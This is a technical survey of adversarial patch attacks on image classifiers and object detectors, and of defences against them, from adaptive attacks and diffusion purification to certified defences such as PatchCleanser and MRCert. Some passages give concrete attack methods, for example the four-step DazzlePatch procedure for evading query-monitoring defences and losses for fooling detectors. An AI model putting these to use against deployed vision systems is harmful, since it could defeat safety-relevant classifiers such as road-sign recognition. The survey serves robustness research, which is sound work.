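The attacker can use the term on the right to find how smoothing the patch would make the defence dim it less. With an approximation that drops this term, the attacker can still find how to raise the loss, but not how to avoid the dimming. That may be why BPDA succeeded on only 18% of images when Naseer, Khan and Porikli tried it on their own defence.

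Chiang and colleagues attacked Digital Watermarking using BPDA with the identity function. This solves the problem Hayes ran into, because the network still has a gradient at the blacked-out pixels and BPDA passes it back to the patch as if the mask weren't there. Hayes had to scatter his altered pixels across the picture to defeat the defence, but these patches stayed inside one square, so the attack remained within the threat model.

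On CIFAR-10, with 5 by 5 patches placed anywhere in the image, Digital Watermarking was again more accurate on attacked images (59.3%) than on clean ones (45.3%), because it always deletes something, and in a clean image it can only delete parts of the object. How much it deletes depends on its thresholds, which Chiang and colleagues tuned by trial and error because Hayes had given no method for setting them. The settings that improved accuracy on attacked images reduced it on clean ones. When the attack included the defence, accuracy on attacked images was 15.6%.

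With the smaller patches, two defences made the networks easier to attack. On MNIST, undefended networks kept 80.1% accuracy against 2 by 2 patches. With *Local Gradients Smoothing*, accuracy was 90.0% when the attack didn't account for the defence, but 60.7% when it did. On CIFAR-10, accuracy against 2 by 2 patches was 20.2% with Digital Watermarking, compared with 25.4% for no defence. A fixed attack cannot reveal this harm because it doesn't exploit what the defence adds.

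### When an adaptive attack is too weak

Almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they picked from three leading conferences, although almost all of these defences had been published with an adaptive evaluation. Most ended up no more robust than a baseline model. The developers of twelve defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

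Researchers often made the mistake of taking an "adaptive" attack that had broken another defence and running it unchanged on their own. Tramèr and colleagues instead read each paper and its code, guessed which component the defence depended on, wrote a loss aimed at that component, and revised it when the attack failed. Their attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers.

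Much of the work went into the loss. They call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, and found that many evaluations had used losses without this property. Even a perfect optimiser would then fail. Hayes's results contain an example, since the patches that made the bare network most confident of a wrong label were also easier for his defence to find. For a defence that looks for patches with a detector $D$, an attacker might maximise

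$$L(x', y) - \mu\, D(x')$$

where $D(x')$ is the detector's confidence that a patch is present and $\mu$ sets how much weight to give to staying hidden.

The choice of optimiser also matters. One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps the $k$ largest outputs of each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, which makes the gradient chaotic, as the designers intended. For losses that are hard to differentiate, Tramèr and colleagues sometimes had more success with a black-box attack that uses only the network's output scores, even though they had full access to the network.

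"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences it examined. Those cases show that a fixed recipe isn't enough, but not whether a program that reads the defence could devise its own attack, which later work on automatic attack writing has taken up. All thirteen defences were designed for distortions limited by a mathematical norm, mostly faint changes to the whole image, so the paper gives no figures for patches.

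### Eleven patch defences for object detectors

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* is the broadest adaptive comparison of patch defences. It covers eleven defences, two of them certified, for object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. The researchers used 13 attack methods against 11 detectors to make 94 kinds of patch, then pasted the patches into photographs from two public collections to get 94,000 images. In most tests, the attacker wants the detector to miss a person, and every person in the picture has the patch pasted on them.

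The score is average precision (AP) for people, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the detector misses people or draws false boxes. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. The detectors averaged 92.7 on clean images and 30.7 on images with patches. NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard each raised the average to about 76. NutNet is a network trained to reproduce only clean images, and it masks whatever it fails to reproduce. PAD looks for regions that don't fit their surroundings and takes about 30 seconds per image. NAPGuard is a detector trained to find patches. *Local Gradients Smoothing* reached 71.6 and DIFFender 56.2.

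All these figures come from fixed attacks. The researchers call their setting white-box because the attacker knows the detector, but the patches in the collection were not built against any defence.

Some earlier papers had scored defences only by how accurately they locate the patch. The comparison measures this by overlap,

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the patch pixels that the defence marked, $FP$ the background pixels it marked by mistake and $FN$ the patch pixels it missed. NAPGuard located patches best by a wide margin. NutNet was only average at this, yet attacks on the detectors it protected succeeded least often. Against TC-EGA, an attack that produces adversarial textures, NAPGuard's masks had an overlap of 49% and the AP was 68.2. PAD's had an overlap of 21% and the AP was 72.8. PAD marks a good deal of background along with the patch, which ruins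 its overlap but still removes the attack. Patch size separates the two measures as well, since the defences found large patches more easily and protected the detectors less well against them. The researchers therefore recommend judging a defence by whether the detector still finds the attacked object.

Most of the defences proved much weaker against adaptive attacks. SAC, which outlines patches with a segmentation network, was easy to bypass, while PAD was largely unaffected. DIFFender held up better than NutNet, as did Zmask, which searches for abnormally strong responses inside the network, and Jedi, which searches for regions of high entropy. A patch that suppresses these properties is much less effective.

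The reliability of this ranking depends on the attacks, which the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* describes. The researchers tested SAC, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet with the adaptive attacks from the papers that had proposed these defences. Tramèr and colleagues found evaluations of this kind inadequate for other defences. For Adyolo and NAPGuard, which are themselves detectors, the researchers added the defence's output to the loss, and for *Local Gradients Smoothing* they rewarded smooth patches.

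PAD faced the weakest attack. It relies on the Segment Anything Model, a large network that outlines objects, and the researchers considered its gradients out of reach, so they only required the patch to resemble its surroundings. But the Segment Anything Model is a neural network, and an attacker could backpropagate through it and use BPDA for the steps around it. Until someone tries this, PAD's good result mostly reflects the difficulty of attacking it. Two other defences differ from their published versions. The team rebuilt DIFFender from incomplete code, and its version of *Local Gradients Smoothing* fills in the suspicious regions instead of dimming them, as the original does.

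### Randomness and purification

The detector comparison attributes DIFFender's resilience to the randomness of its diffusion model, which it says makes an adaptive patch hard to train. Researchers disagree about whether randomness offers any protection beyond making attacks harder, and most of that debate has been about purification of whole images.

Diffusion purification combines all the causes of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues described. It runs a large network many times, adding fresh noise each time, and the full gradient takes so much memory that testers often approximate it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced DiffPure, reported that adaptive attacks lowered its accuracy much further than standard ones. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) computed gradients through the purifier or through a version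 with fewer denoising steps. It found that plain projected gradient descent with EOT broke these defences more often than AutoAttack, a widely used set of standard attacks. *DiffAttack* (2023) reduced memory use by recomputing the chain of denoising steps one segment at a time, and added a loss term that increases the error in the intermediate reconstructions.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that EOT can mislead an attack because it averages gradients over all runs of a purifier, and a change to the image that defeats some runs may work against the change that defeats others. Their attack instead concentrates on the runs that look vulnerable.

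They also objected to how testers count. A random defence usually gets one try per image. If it errs with probability $p$ on each run, an attacker who submits the same image $n$ times gets at least one error with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.2$, the defence has 80% accuracy against a single try, but an attacker who gets ten tries has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether ten tries are allowed depends on the threat model. An attacker may be able to submit the same file to an upload filter repeatedly, but may not be able to do so at a bank that checks one photograph per application. Reporting one run per image in effect assumes that the attacker gets only one try.

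Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, make the strongest case against diffusion-based purification. They prove that a gradient attack on this defence acts on the diffusion model more than on the classifier, and makes the purifier itself produce adversarial images. They argue that purification looked robust because earlier tests used inaccurate gradients and judged each image by a single random run. *DiffBreak* reports that the defence collapses when both flaws are corrected.

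*TARO* (2026) later tested defences with DiffBreak's low-frequency attack, which makes broad, smooth changes that a denoiser tends to leave in place. DiffPure and a one-step denoiser both fell to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the paper reports that its own purifier did substantially better. The test used only 64 images. That is enough to show a collapse, because a defence with a true accuracy above about 5% would rarely get all 64 wrong, but it is too few to rank defences that keep some accuracy. The attack limits how different the image may look instead of how much each pixel may change, so by the rule of Carlini and colleagues it does not break a defence claimed to be robust only to small pixel changes.

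These results are relevant to DIFFender, which belongs to the same family of defences. Its own evaluation used adaptive patches that relied on BPDA and related gradient approximations, the kind that Kassis and colleagues blame for inflated scores. Its accuracy of 88.3% against Brown's patches may therefore be high in good part because the attack was weak.

The newest attempt to make randomness work is from November 2026. Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, took a network already trained on attacked images, froze it, and inserted small trainable units before its activation functions. They trained these units with random noise added to the input, and the finished defence adds fresh noise before every prediction. The aim was reliable labels with gradients that point in unrelated directions from one noise sample to the next. If $\mu$ is the true average gradient and $V$ the spread of single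 gradients around it, the estimate $\hat g_K$ from $K$ samples has the error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g_K - \mu \rVert^2 = \frac{V}{K}$$

so an attacker needs more samples the weaker $\mu$ is compared with $V$.

Ye and colleagues measured the cosine between pairs of gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It averaged 0.43 when they only added noise to the original network and 0.001 with their method. If all the gradients have about the same length, an attacker needs one or two samples against the network with plain noise, and about a thousand against the new method, before the error shrinks to the size of the signal.

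On CIFAR-10, the defence kept 76.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, which could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, while the original network kept 47.0%. The defence's accuracy on clean images was 82.3%. Ye and colleagues also varied the number of EOT samples. Without their final smoothing filter, accuracy fell from 74.9% with 5 samples to 68.7% with 30, and was still falling. With the filter, it fell from 80.5% to 79.7% and levelled off after about ten samples.

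That levelling off is the best evidence for the defence, but some other results look like gradient masking. Projected gradient descent with exact gradients left 78.3% accuracy after 100 steps. Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries random squares of colour, left 75.7%. A cruder attack, which switched the noise off and ignored the filter on the backward pass, matched Square Attack within the margin of error. An attack with exact gradients should reduce accuracy at least as much as either of these. When Ye and colleagues turned off the noise in the unfiltered version, accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.4%, well below the original network's. The new units did not make the network itself more robust, so the protection comes from the noise.

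This approach looks less promising for patches. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about three times the change the attacker is allowed to make in these tests. But a patch can change a pixel all the way from 0 to 1, and Kang and colleagues found that noise strong enough to destroy a patch also destroys the picture.

### Defences that watch the queries

Another kind of defence, called a stateful defence, tries to detect attacks while they are happening. Attackers who can only query a classifier send it hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one image. A stateful defence records past queries and raises an alarm when new ones look like variations on them. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2026), Ali, Azad and colleagues retested three such defences that were claimed to stop every attack of the strongest kind then known.

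GWAD looks for patterns in the differences between consecutive queries, but the ordinary Square Attack defeated it. With a limit of 0.05 on the change to each pixel value, the attack succeeded on 99.8% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and GWAD flagged 0.7% of the queries. GWAD's designers had measured distortion by the total change to the image instead of the largest change to any pixel. This difference only partly explains the result, because with a limit of 0.01 the attack still succeeded on 63.8% of images, and nearly all of these also met the designers' own limit.

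QPA groups similar queries into graphs and judges the graphs. Ali and colleagues tested it with Square Attack, which succeeded on 1.0% of images when they limited the total change and on 32.5% when they limited the change per pixel. Changing 150 squares at a time and allowing four restarts raised the second rate to 67.5%.

AdvQDet was harder to evade. It compares images using a network trained to recognise manipulated copies, and usually detects an attack by the third query. Ali and colleagues wrote a new attack against it, DazzlePatch, which despite its name produces no adversarial patch.

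1. Cut out the centre of the target image, 160 or 170 pixels wide out of 224.
2. Paste it into a different photograph for every query, so that no two queries look alike.
3. Optimise the centre with Square Attack, and continue after the label changes until the wrong label has high confidence.
4. Put the original border back and submit the result.

One run of 700 queries against AdvQDet succeeded on 21.0% of 200 ImageNet images, and nine restarts raised this to 39.0%. Restarts are realistic because a defence of this kind cannot keep its records of past queries for ever. The headline figure of 75.5% required 21 restarts and a pixel limit of 0.09, almost twice the 0.05 used in AdvQDet's own tests, so 39.0% is the fair figure for judging AdvQDet's original claim.

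The retest also measured false alarms, which AdvQDet's designers had not reported. Road signs of different classes look much alike, and with a similarity threshold of 0.90 the defence wrongly flagged 90.7% of 30 km/h speed-limit signs as repeats of some other sign. A stricter threshold of 0.95 lowered this to 31.8%. A false alarm can lead to a wrong label, because AdvQDet returns the stored label of the image that a suspicious query resembles.

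Adding random cropping to AdvQDet cut the 75.5% to 49.0%, because cropping removes much of the borrowed border. Ali and colleagues then adapted the attack again, using a smaller centre and 5,000 queries, averaged 20 at a time. Success in a single run at the 0.05 limit rose from 11.0% to 17.0%. The randomness made the attack need many more queries but did not stop it.

Monitoring queries could in principle also hinder query attacks that change small regions of an image, such as the coloured rectangles of Gupta and colleagues, which take up to 10,000 queries. It does nothing against a patch that the attacker has fully developed on another network and submits only once.

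### Disrupted gradients presented as a defence

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, deliberately tried to make gradients useless to an attacker, which Athalye and colleagues had treated as a flaw in a defence. They trained classifiers by reinforcement learning, in which the network guesses a label, often at random, and receives a reward of 1 if the guess is right. Under an attack using 250 steps of projected gradient descent, a small network trained this way had 55.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.0% after ordinary training. Its accuracy on clean images was about two percentage points lower.

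Their explanation is that the steps of the attack cancel out. If step $t$ has length $\ell_t$ and direction $u_t$, the distance covered after $\tau$ steps satisfies

$$\lVert x_\tau - x_0\rVert^2 = \sum_{t} \ell_t^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} \ell_i\,\ell_j\,\langle u_i, u_j\rangle$$

When the steps point in similar directions, the second sum is large and positive, and the attack moves the image far from its starting point. The cosine between consecutive attack gradients was about 0.8 on the ordinary network and about −0.2 on the new one, where the gradients were also much shorter. Zou and colleagues use this to derive a bound on how much damage the attack can do. The bound holds only for the images that this attack passes through, not for adversarial images that another method would reach.

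Other attacks still worked against the network trained with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy fell to 8.3% on adversarial images made against the ordinary network. Under the first attack in AutoAttack, it scored 16.7% and the ordinary network 15.4%. Under Square Attack, the scores were 12.0% and 11.6%. Zou and colleagues say that the adversarial regions are still there and are only harder to find by gradient descent. Their tests show that reinforcement learning alone is not a general defence.

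The evidence is stronger for the combination with adversarial training. Under the same AutoAttack component, the combined network kept 36.3% accuracy, compared with 24.9% for adversarial training alone. Under Square Attack, the figures were 32.4% and 19.6%. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so masked gradients cannot easily account for the whole advantage. The combined network still masks gradients, though. Projected gradient descent with full access to the combined network left it with 48.6% accuracy, while images made against the network with adversarial training alone reduced the combined network's accuracy to 22.6%. The lower figure is therefore the better upper bound on its accuracy for that size of distortion.

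The baseline was also weak. Both networks were trained on single-step attacks with a budget of 3/255, and under projected gradient descent attacks, adversarial training alone scored no higher than ordinary training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training by itself, so a comparison with a well-trained baseline would be informative. Zou and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not design an attack specifically for their networks. Every test also changed the whole image, so the paper does not show how such a network would respond to a patch.

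### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training has held up better in such tests than most defences. When Athalye and colleagues studied the nine ICLR defences, the version by Madry, Makelov and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, and they could not invalidate the claims made for it. Adversarial training adds no component that hides the network's gradients, so attacks that use them still often succeed, though less often than against the same network without this training.

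Adversarial training protects a network only against the kinds of attack it trained on. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) attacked networks that had been trained against faint changes to the whole image. They used adversarial patterns inside spectacle frames, which covered 6.5% of a face picture. The best network fell below 40% accuracy under strong attacks, and it had already lost about 20 percentage points on clean images. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, scored below 20%. With adversarial stickers on 40 stop signs, the best adversarially trained network scored below 50% and the best smoothed one just above 60%.

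Wu and colleagues considered two explanations: either robust training is too hard, or these networks had trained for the wrong attack. The same networks did much better against the faint changes they had trained on, which points to the wrong attack. So they changed the training. In their threat model the attacker places a rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fills it with almost any content. With $A(x,\delta,l)$ for the image $x$ with content $\delta$ pasted at location $l$, the training looks for the weights

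$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta,\, l}\; L\big(A(x,\delta,l),\, y;\, \theta\big)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is a patch attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. The trained networks were reportedly highly robust to the spectacle frames, the stickers and Brown's patches, none of which is a plain rectangle made for the purpose.

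An attacker with full knowledge of this defence has little to exploit beyond the network itself, so an ordinary white-box patch attack is already close to an adaptive one. But if the attack used for the inner search during training misses the worst rectangles, the network never learns to resist them, and a tester who uses the same attack will miss them too. Chiang and colleagues left adversarial training out of their comparison partly for this reason, citing a newer attack that found 47% more adversarial images than gradient methods had. They also lacked the computing power to train against a patch in every possible position.

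## Proofs that no patch of a given size can succeed

A proof covers every patch in the threat model, including patches that nobody has thought of, so it cannot make a defence look better than it is, as a weak attack can. Such guarantees have usually lowered accuracy on clean images, increased computing time, or both.

### Interval bounds

After breaking two cleaning defences, Chiang and colleagues built the first certified defence against patches. It uses interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest values that each number in the network can take.

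The calculation starts with a patch at one fixed position. Pixels under the patch may have any value from 0 to 1, and all other pixels keep their actual values. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights $W$ and adds a constant $b$. If the inputs lie between $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$, each output lies within a certain radius of a centre:

$$\text{centre} = W\,\frac{\overline{x}+\underline{x}}{2} + b, \qquad \text{radius} = |W|\,\frac{\overline{x}-\underline{x}}{2}$$

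where $|W|$ contains the weights without their signs. Take a neuron that computes $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1$, where $x_1 = 0.5$ lies outside the patch and $x_2$ lies under it. The centre is 0.5 and the radius 1.5, so the output is somewhere between −1 and 2. The usual next step, which sets negative numbers to zero, turns this into an interval from 0 to 2.

Repeating this layer by layer gives an interval for each class score. The label is safe if the lowest possible score of the true class $y$ is above the highest possible score of every other class, wherever the patch sits:

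$$\min_{l\in\mathcal{L}}\left(\underline{z}_y(l) - \max_{c\neq y}\overline{z}_c(l)\right) > 0$$

For a 5 by 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image, this means 784 passes through the network, one for each position.

The intervals are wider than necessary because the method ignores how the numbers depend on each other. Suppose two neurons copy the same pixel, which can take any value from 0 to 1, and a later neuron subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. This excess width builds up over many layers. Chiang and colleagues therefore train the network to produce narrow intervals, by computing the cross-entropy loss from the worst-case differences between class scores instead of the scores themselves.

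On MNIST with 2 by 2 patches, the defence certified 91.6% of images. Clean accuracy was 98.5%, about the same as without the defence. A gradient attack left 93.9% of a sample of 400 images correctly classified, so the upper bound on accuracy from the attack is close to the certified lower bound. With 5 by 5 patches, certified accuracy fell to 62.0% on MNIST and was only 24.9% on CIFAR-10.

Training against every patch position is slow. For a small CIFAR-10 network and 5 by 5 patches, it took about 46 hours of GPU time and gave 22.0% certified accuracy. Training against ten random positions per image took less than an hour and gave 18.6%. The time saved made it practical to train a larger network, which reached 47.8% clean and 30.3% certified accuracy. Sampling positions during training does not weaken the proof, because certification still checks every position. Chiang and colleagues thought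 the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

### Limiting how far a patch can reach

Other defences let a patch affect only a minority of the network's evidence. Levine and Feizi introduced one, derandomised smoothing, in 2020. In its strip version, the classifier receives one narrow vertical strip of the image at a time, with the rest blanked out, and its prediction for each strip counts as one vote for a class. Derandomised smoothing counts every strip, so its guarantee is exact, whereas ordinary randomised smoothing samples its votes and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

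With one strip of width $b$ starting at each column, a patch $p$ pixels wide touches at most $p+b-1$ strips. In the worst case each of these moves its vote from the true class to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two. The label is therefore safe if

$$n_y - \max_{c\neq y} n_c > 2(p+b-1)$$

where $n_c$ is the number of votes for class $c$. For strips of 19 pixels and a patch of 32 on a 224-pixel image, the patch reaches 50 of the 224 strips, and the true class needs a lead of more than 100 votes. It certainly has that lead if 163 strips vote for it, even if all the others agree on the same wrong label.

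A 19-pixel strip shows less than a tenth of the picture, and many objects are hard to recognise from that. In a comparison by Xiang and colleagues, derandomised smoothing classified 44.4% of clean ImageNet images correctly and certified 14.0% against patches covering 2% of the image, taking 4.7 seconds per image. In 2022, Salman, Jain and colleagues used a vision transformer as the classifier, which can leave out the blanked blocks. Zhou and colleagues list 69.3% clean accuracy for this version and 38.3% certified accuracy against 32-pixel patches.

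PatchGuard, published in 2021 by Xiang and others, gets a similar effect in a single pass. The receptive field of a feature is the part of the image that can affect it. In most modern networks the last features depend on most or all of the picture, so a small patch can corrupt all of them. PatchGuard uses a network whose features each see only a small square. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PatchCURE*, give the largest number of features that a patch can corrupt along one side of the feature map:

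$$p_f = \left\lceil \frac{p+r-1}{s} \right\rceil$$

where $r$ is the width of the receptive field and $s$ the distance between neighbouring fields. With $r = 17$ and $s = 8$, a 32-pixel patch corrupts at most 6 by 6 features, or 36 of the 676 that fit on a 224-pixel image.

The defence then has to combine the features so that the 36 corrupted ones can't decide the label. One way is to clip what each feature adds to a class score, say to between 0 and 1. The corrupted features can then add at most 36 points to a wrong class. If the true class leads by more than 36 points on the other 640 features for every possible patch position, no patch of that size can change the label.

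PatchGuard took only 44 milliseconds per image and certified 26.0% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the image. Its accuracy on images without patches was 54.6%, while standard networks exceed 80%.

### Two rounds of masks

PatchCleanser lets the defender keep a standard network. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so PatchCleanser tries many masks, at least one of which covers the whole patch and lets the network classify the rest of the picture. The difficulty is identifying that mask without trusting predictions that the attacker may control.

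The masks come first. They have to cover every position of a patch with side $p$ in an image with side $n$. With $k$ masks along each side, Xiang and colleagues set the step $s$ between masks and the mask width $m$ to

$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p+s-1$$

For a 32-pixel patch, a 224-pixel image and $k=6$, this gives a step of 33 and masks 64 pixels wide. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160 in each direction. A patch that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 63, the last pixel of the first mask, and one that starts at pixel 33 falls under the second. The 36 masks therefore cover all 37,249 positions of the patch. If the patch were one pixel wider, it could start at pixel 32 and no mask would cover it completely, so the defender must not underestimate the patch size.

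PatchCleanser then classifies an image as follows.

1. Apply each of the 36 masks in turn and classify the 36 masked images.
2. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
3. Otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the most common one, add every mask in turn on top of it, and classify again. If the added masks never change the prediction, return it.
4. If no minority prediction passes this test, return the most common label.

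The guarantee applies to any clean image $x$ for which every pair of masks leaves the correct label in place:

$$f(x\odot m_1\odot m_2) = y \quad\text{for all masks } m_1, m_2$$

A mask may also be paired with itself, so single masks are included. To see why this is enough, let $x'$ be the same image with a patch on it, and let $m^*$ be a mask that covers the patch. Then $x'\odot m^* = x\odot m^*$, because the mask removes everything the attacker changed, and this remains true when another mask is added. Every prediction that involves $m^*$ is therefore $y$. A wrong label has no way through the procedure:

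- Step 2 returns a label only if all single masks agree on it. One of them is $m^*$, whose prediction is $y$, so the label is $y$.
- A wrong label passes step 3 only if no added mask changes it. But adding $m^*$ changes the prediction to $y$.
- Step 4 could return a wrong label only if that label were the most common one. In that case $m^*$ would have given a minority prediction of $y$, no added mask would have changed it, and step 3 would already have returned $y$.

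The proof makes no assumptions about the content of the patch, the attacker's knowledge or the network's architecture.

Certifying an image takes 666 predictions, one for each of the 36 single masks and each of the 630 pairs, and all of them must be correct. Classifying an image usually takes fewer predictions, because the masks tend to agree in the first round on clean images. Xiang and colleagues measured an average of 672 milliseconds per image with a vision transformer, about 40 times the 17 milliseconds the model takes without the defence.

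The table gives clean and certified accuracy in percent. The certified patches cover 2% of an ImageNet image and 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image. The first row comes from Chiang and colleagues and the others from Xiang and colleagues.

| Defence | ImageNet clean | ImageNet certified | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 certified | Milliseconds per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, large network | – | – | 47.8 | 30.3 | – |
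| Derandomised smoothing | 44.4 | 14.0 | 83.9 | 56.2 | 4,740 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6 | 26.0 | 83.9 | 47.3 | 44 |
| PatchCleanser, ResNet | 81.6 | 53.0 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 570 |
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 83.9 | 62.1 | 98.7 | 89.1 | 672 |

With the vision transformer, PatchCleanser certifies more ImageNet images than the earlier defences classify correctly without an attack. The undefended transformer scores 84.8%, so the defence lowers clean accuracy by about one point. The CIFAR-10 columns are somewhat biased towards PatchCleanser because its networks were pretrained on ImageNet and received the images enlarged to 224 pixels, while derandomised smoothing used the original 32.

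Xiang and colleagues also ran a fixed attack, made against the transformer without PatchCleanser, on 1,000 ImageNet images. PatchCleanser's accuracy was 77.2% when the attack used 100 steps and one random patch position, and 69.9% when it used 200 steps and ten positions. The certified accuracy on these images was 63.6%, so PatchCleanser's true robust accuracy on them lies between 63.6% and 69.9%.

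Certified accuracy varied widely between classes. PatchCleanser certified every test image of hamsters and African hunting dogs, but only 4% of those of screens and of Appenzeller dogs. Accuracy was generally higher for larger objects, because a mask can cover a small object completely. It fell as the assumed patch grew, to 46.1% for patches of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5% for patches of 112 by 112, which cover a quarter of the image.

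Training the network on masked images helps, because every certificate depends on them. Blanking out random squares during training raised the ResNet's certified accuracy from 41.6% to 53.0% on ImageNet and from 39.4% to 78.8% on CIFAR-10. The transformer gained less than three points on ImageNet. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, instead trained on the masks from the certification set that caused the largest loss. With 3% patches and nine masks, this raised a transformer's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 52.5% to 57.7%. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that the effect can be much larger on road signs, where one mask can hide what distinguishes the classes.

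A defence can certify more images if it only has to raise an alarm. Minority Reports, an earlier defence, slides a mask over the image and looks for disagreement among the predictions. In the implementation by Xiang and colleagues, it reached 74.3% certified accuracy on ImageNet against patches covering 2% of the image. But this figure counts an alarm as a success, and an attacker who wants to disable the system can trigger alarms at will. In a driverless car, for instance, no human can take over when this happens.

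### Buying speed with accuracy

PatchCleanser is faster with fewer masks, but each mask has to be larger. With four masks instead of 36, the formula above makes each one 128 pixels wide, which covers nearly a third of the picture. The time falls to 79 milliseconds and clean accuracy hardly changes, at 82.7%, but certified accuracy drops from about 62% to 44.3%.

PatchCURE saves time in a different way. Xiang and colleagues observed that masking the image requires rerunning the whole network for every mask, while PatchGuard computes its features only once but each feature draws on too little of the image. They split the network in two. The front part runs once and has small receptive fields, so a patch corrupts only a limited block of its features. The defence then applies PatchCleanser's masks to those features and reruns only the back part, which draws on the whole image.

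The position of the split sets the cost. If the front part accounts for a share $\alpha$ of the computation and the back part runs $N$ times, the cost relative to one ordinary pass is

$$\alpha + N(1-\alpha)$$

With 36 masks and a split halfway through the computation, the defence needs 18.5 times the computation of an undefended network, about half of what masking the image itself needs. This multiple gets close to 1 only if the part after the split is tiny. If that part accounts for 1% of the network's computation, the multiple is 1.35. This is why the fastest versions of PatchCURE have little more than a linear layer and a classification head after the split. Xiang and colleagues report that these versions run about as fast as an undefended network, and that their clean and certified accuracy is 16 to 23 points higher than that of earlier defences of similar speed.

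Moving the split towards the image makes the defence slower and more accurate, and at the extreme, PatchCURE is identical to PatchCleanser. Zhou and colleagues later tested a version on ImageNet with the split near the middle. Its clean accuracy was 81.4% and its certified accuracy against 32-pixel patches was 53.4%, compared with 83.9% and 62.1% for PatchCleanser. The two networks were pre-trained differently, so the split may not account for the whole difference.

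### Images that already carry a patch

The certificates described so far are for clean test images with known labels. An engineer can use them before deployment to find what share of images the defence can protect. Once in use, the system receives images that may already carry a patch and whose correct labels are unknown. Its operator would like a certificate for each image it receives, so that the system can act on certified labels and treat the rest with caution.

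An obvious approach is to let the network's own prediction stand in for the correct label. The system would then certify an image if every pair of masks gives the same label as the unmasked image. Zhou and colleagues proved that this can never certify the images that matter most. Suppose a clean image $x$ passes the test, and a patched version $x'$ fools the network. Some mask $m$ covers the patch, so

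$$f(x'\odot m) = f(x\odot m) = f(x) \neq f(x')$$

At least one masked prediction therefore differs from the unmasked one, and $x'$ fails the test. PatchCleanser and PatchCURE still return the right label for $x'$, but without a certificate.

A useful certificate for a patched image $x'$ would guarantee that the defence returns the same label for every image that differs from $x'$ by one patch. These images include the clean image $x$, so the certified label would have to match the label the defence gives to $x$. They also include images with the original patch and a second one elsewhere, so the defence has to cope with two patches to certify an image that contains one.

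Making PatchCleanser resistant to two patches doesn't solve this. It would protect the clean image against two patches, but an image that already carries one would fail the test for the same reason. MRCert, the defence that Zhou and colleagues proposed in October 2026, instead varies the number of masks depending on what it finds.

1. If every pair of masks gives the same label as the unmasked image, return that label.
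2. Otherwise, look for one mask under which no two further masks change the prediction, and return that prediction.
3. Otherwise, look for two masks under which no two further masks change the prediction, and return that prediction.
4. If all this fails, return the label of the unmasked image.

A label from step 1 is certified if every combination of three masks also gives that label. A label from step 2 is certified if there is a mask under which adding any three more doesn't change the prediction. In the second case, if an attacker adds another patch to $x'$ and the mask that was found doesn't cover it, one of the three further masks does. Adding any two more masks to these two doesn't change the prediction, which is the condition in step 3, so the defence still arrives at the same label.

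Engineers can also check in advance how often this will work. If the classifier still labels a clean image correctly under every combination of four masks, then every patched version of that image will get both the right label and a certificate. Zhou and colleagues call such images round-trip certified. They made up 38.7% of ImageNet validation images for 16-pixel patches and 15.6% for 32-pixel patches.

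Zhou and colleagues then attacked 500 random ImageNet images with 16-pixel patches, which cover 0.5% of the picture. The attack used 80 random starts of 150 steps each and reduced the bare network's accuracy to 14.6%. MRCert correctly labelled and certified 35.1% of the patched images that the bare network got wrong. PatchCURE, using the same network, certified none of them, as the proof requires. With 32-pixel patches, the bare network got every image wrong, and MRCert correctly labelled and certified 24.8% of them.

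The 35.1% is a measurement, not a guarantee. The attack targeted the network alone and ignored how MRCert recovers labels, so an attacker who accounted for this might leave fewer images with certificates. MRCert certified correct labels for 44.2% of all 500 patched images, whether or not the patch fooled the network. The round-trip figure implies that no attack within the threat model can bring that share below about 38.7%, apart from sampling error.

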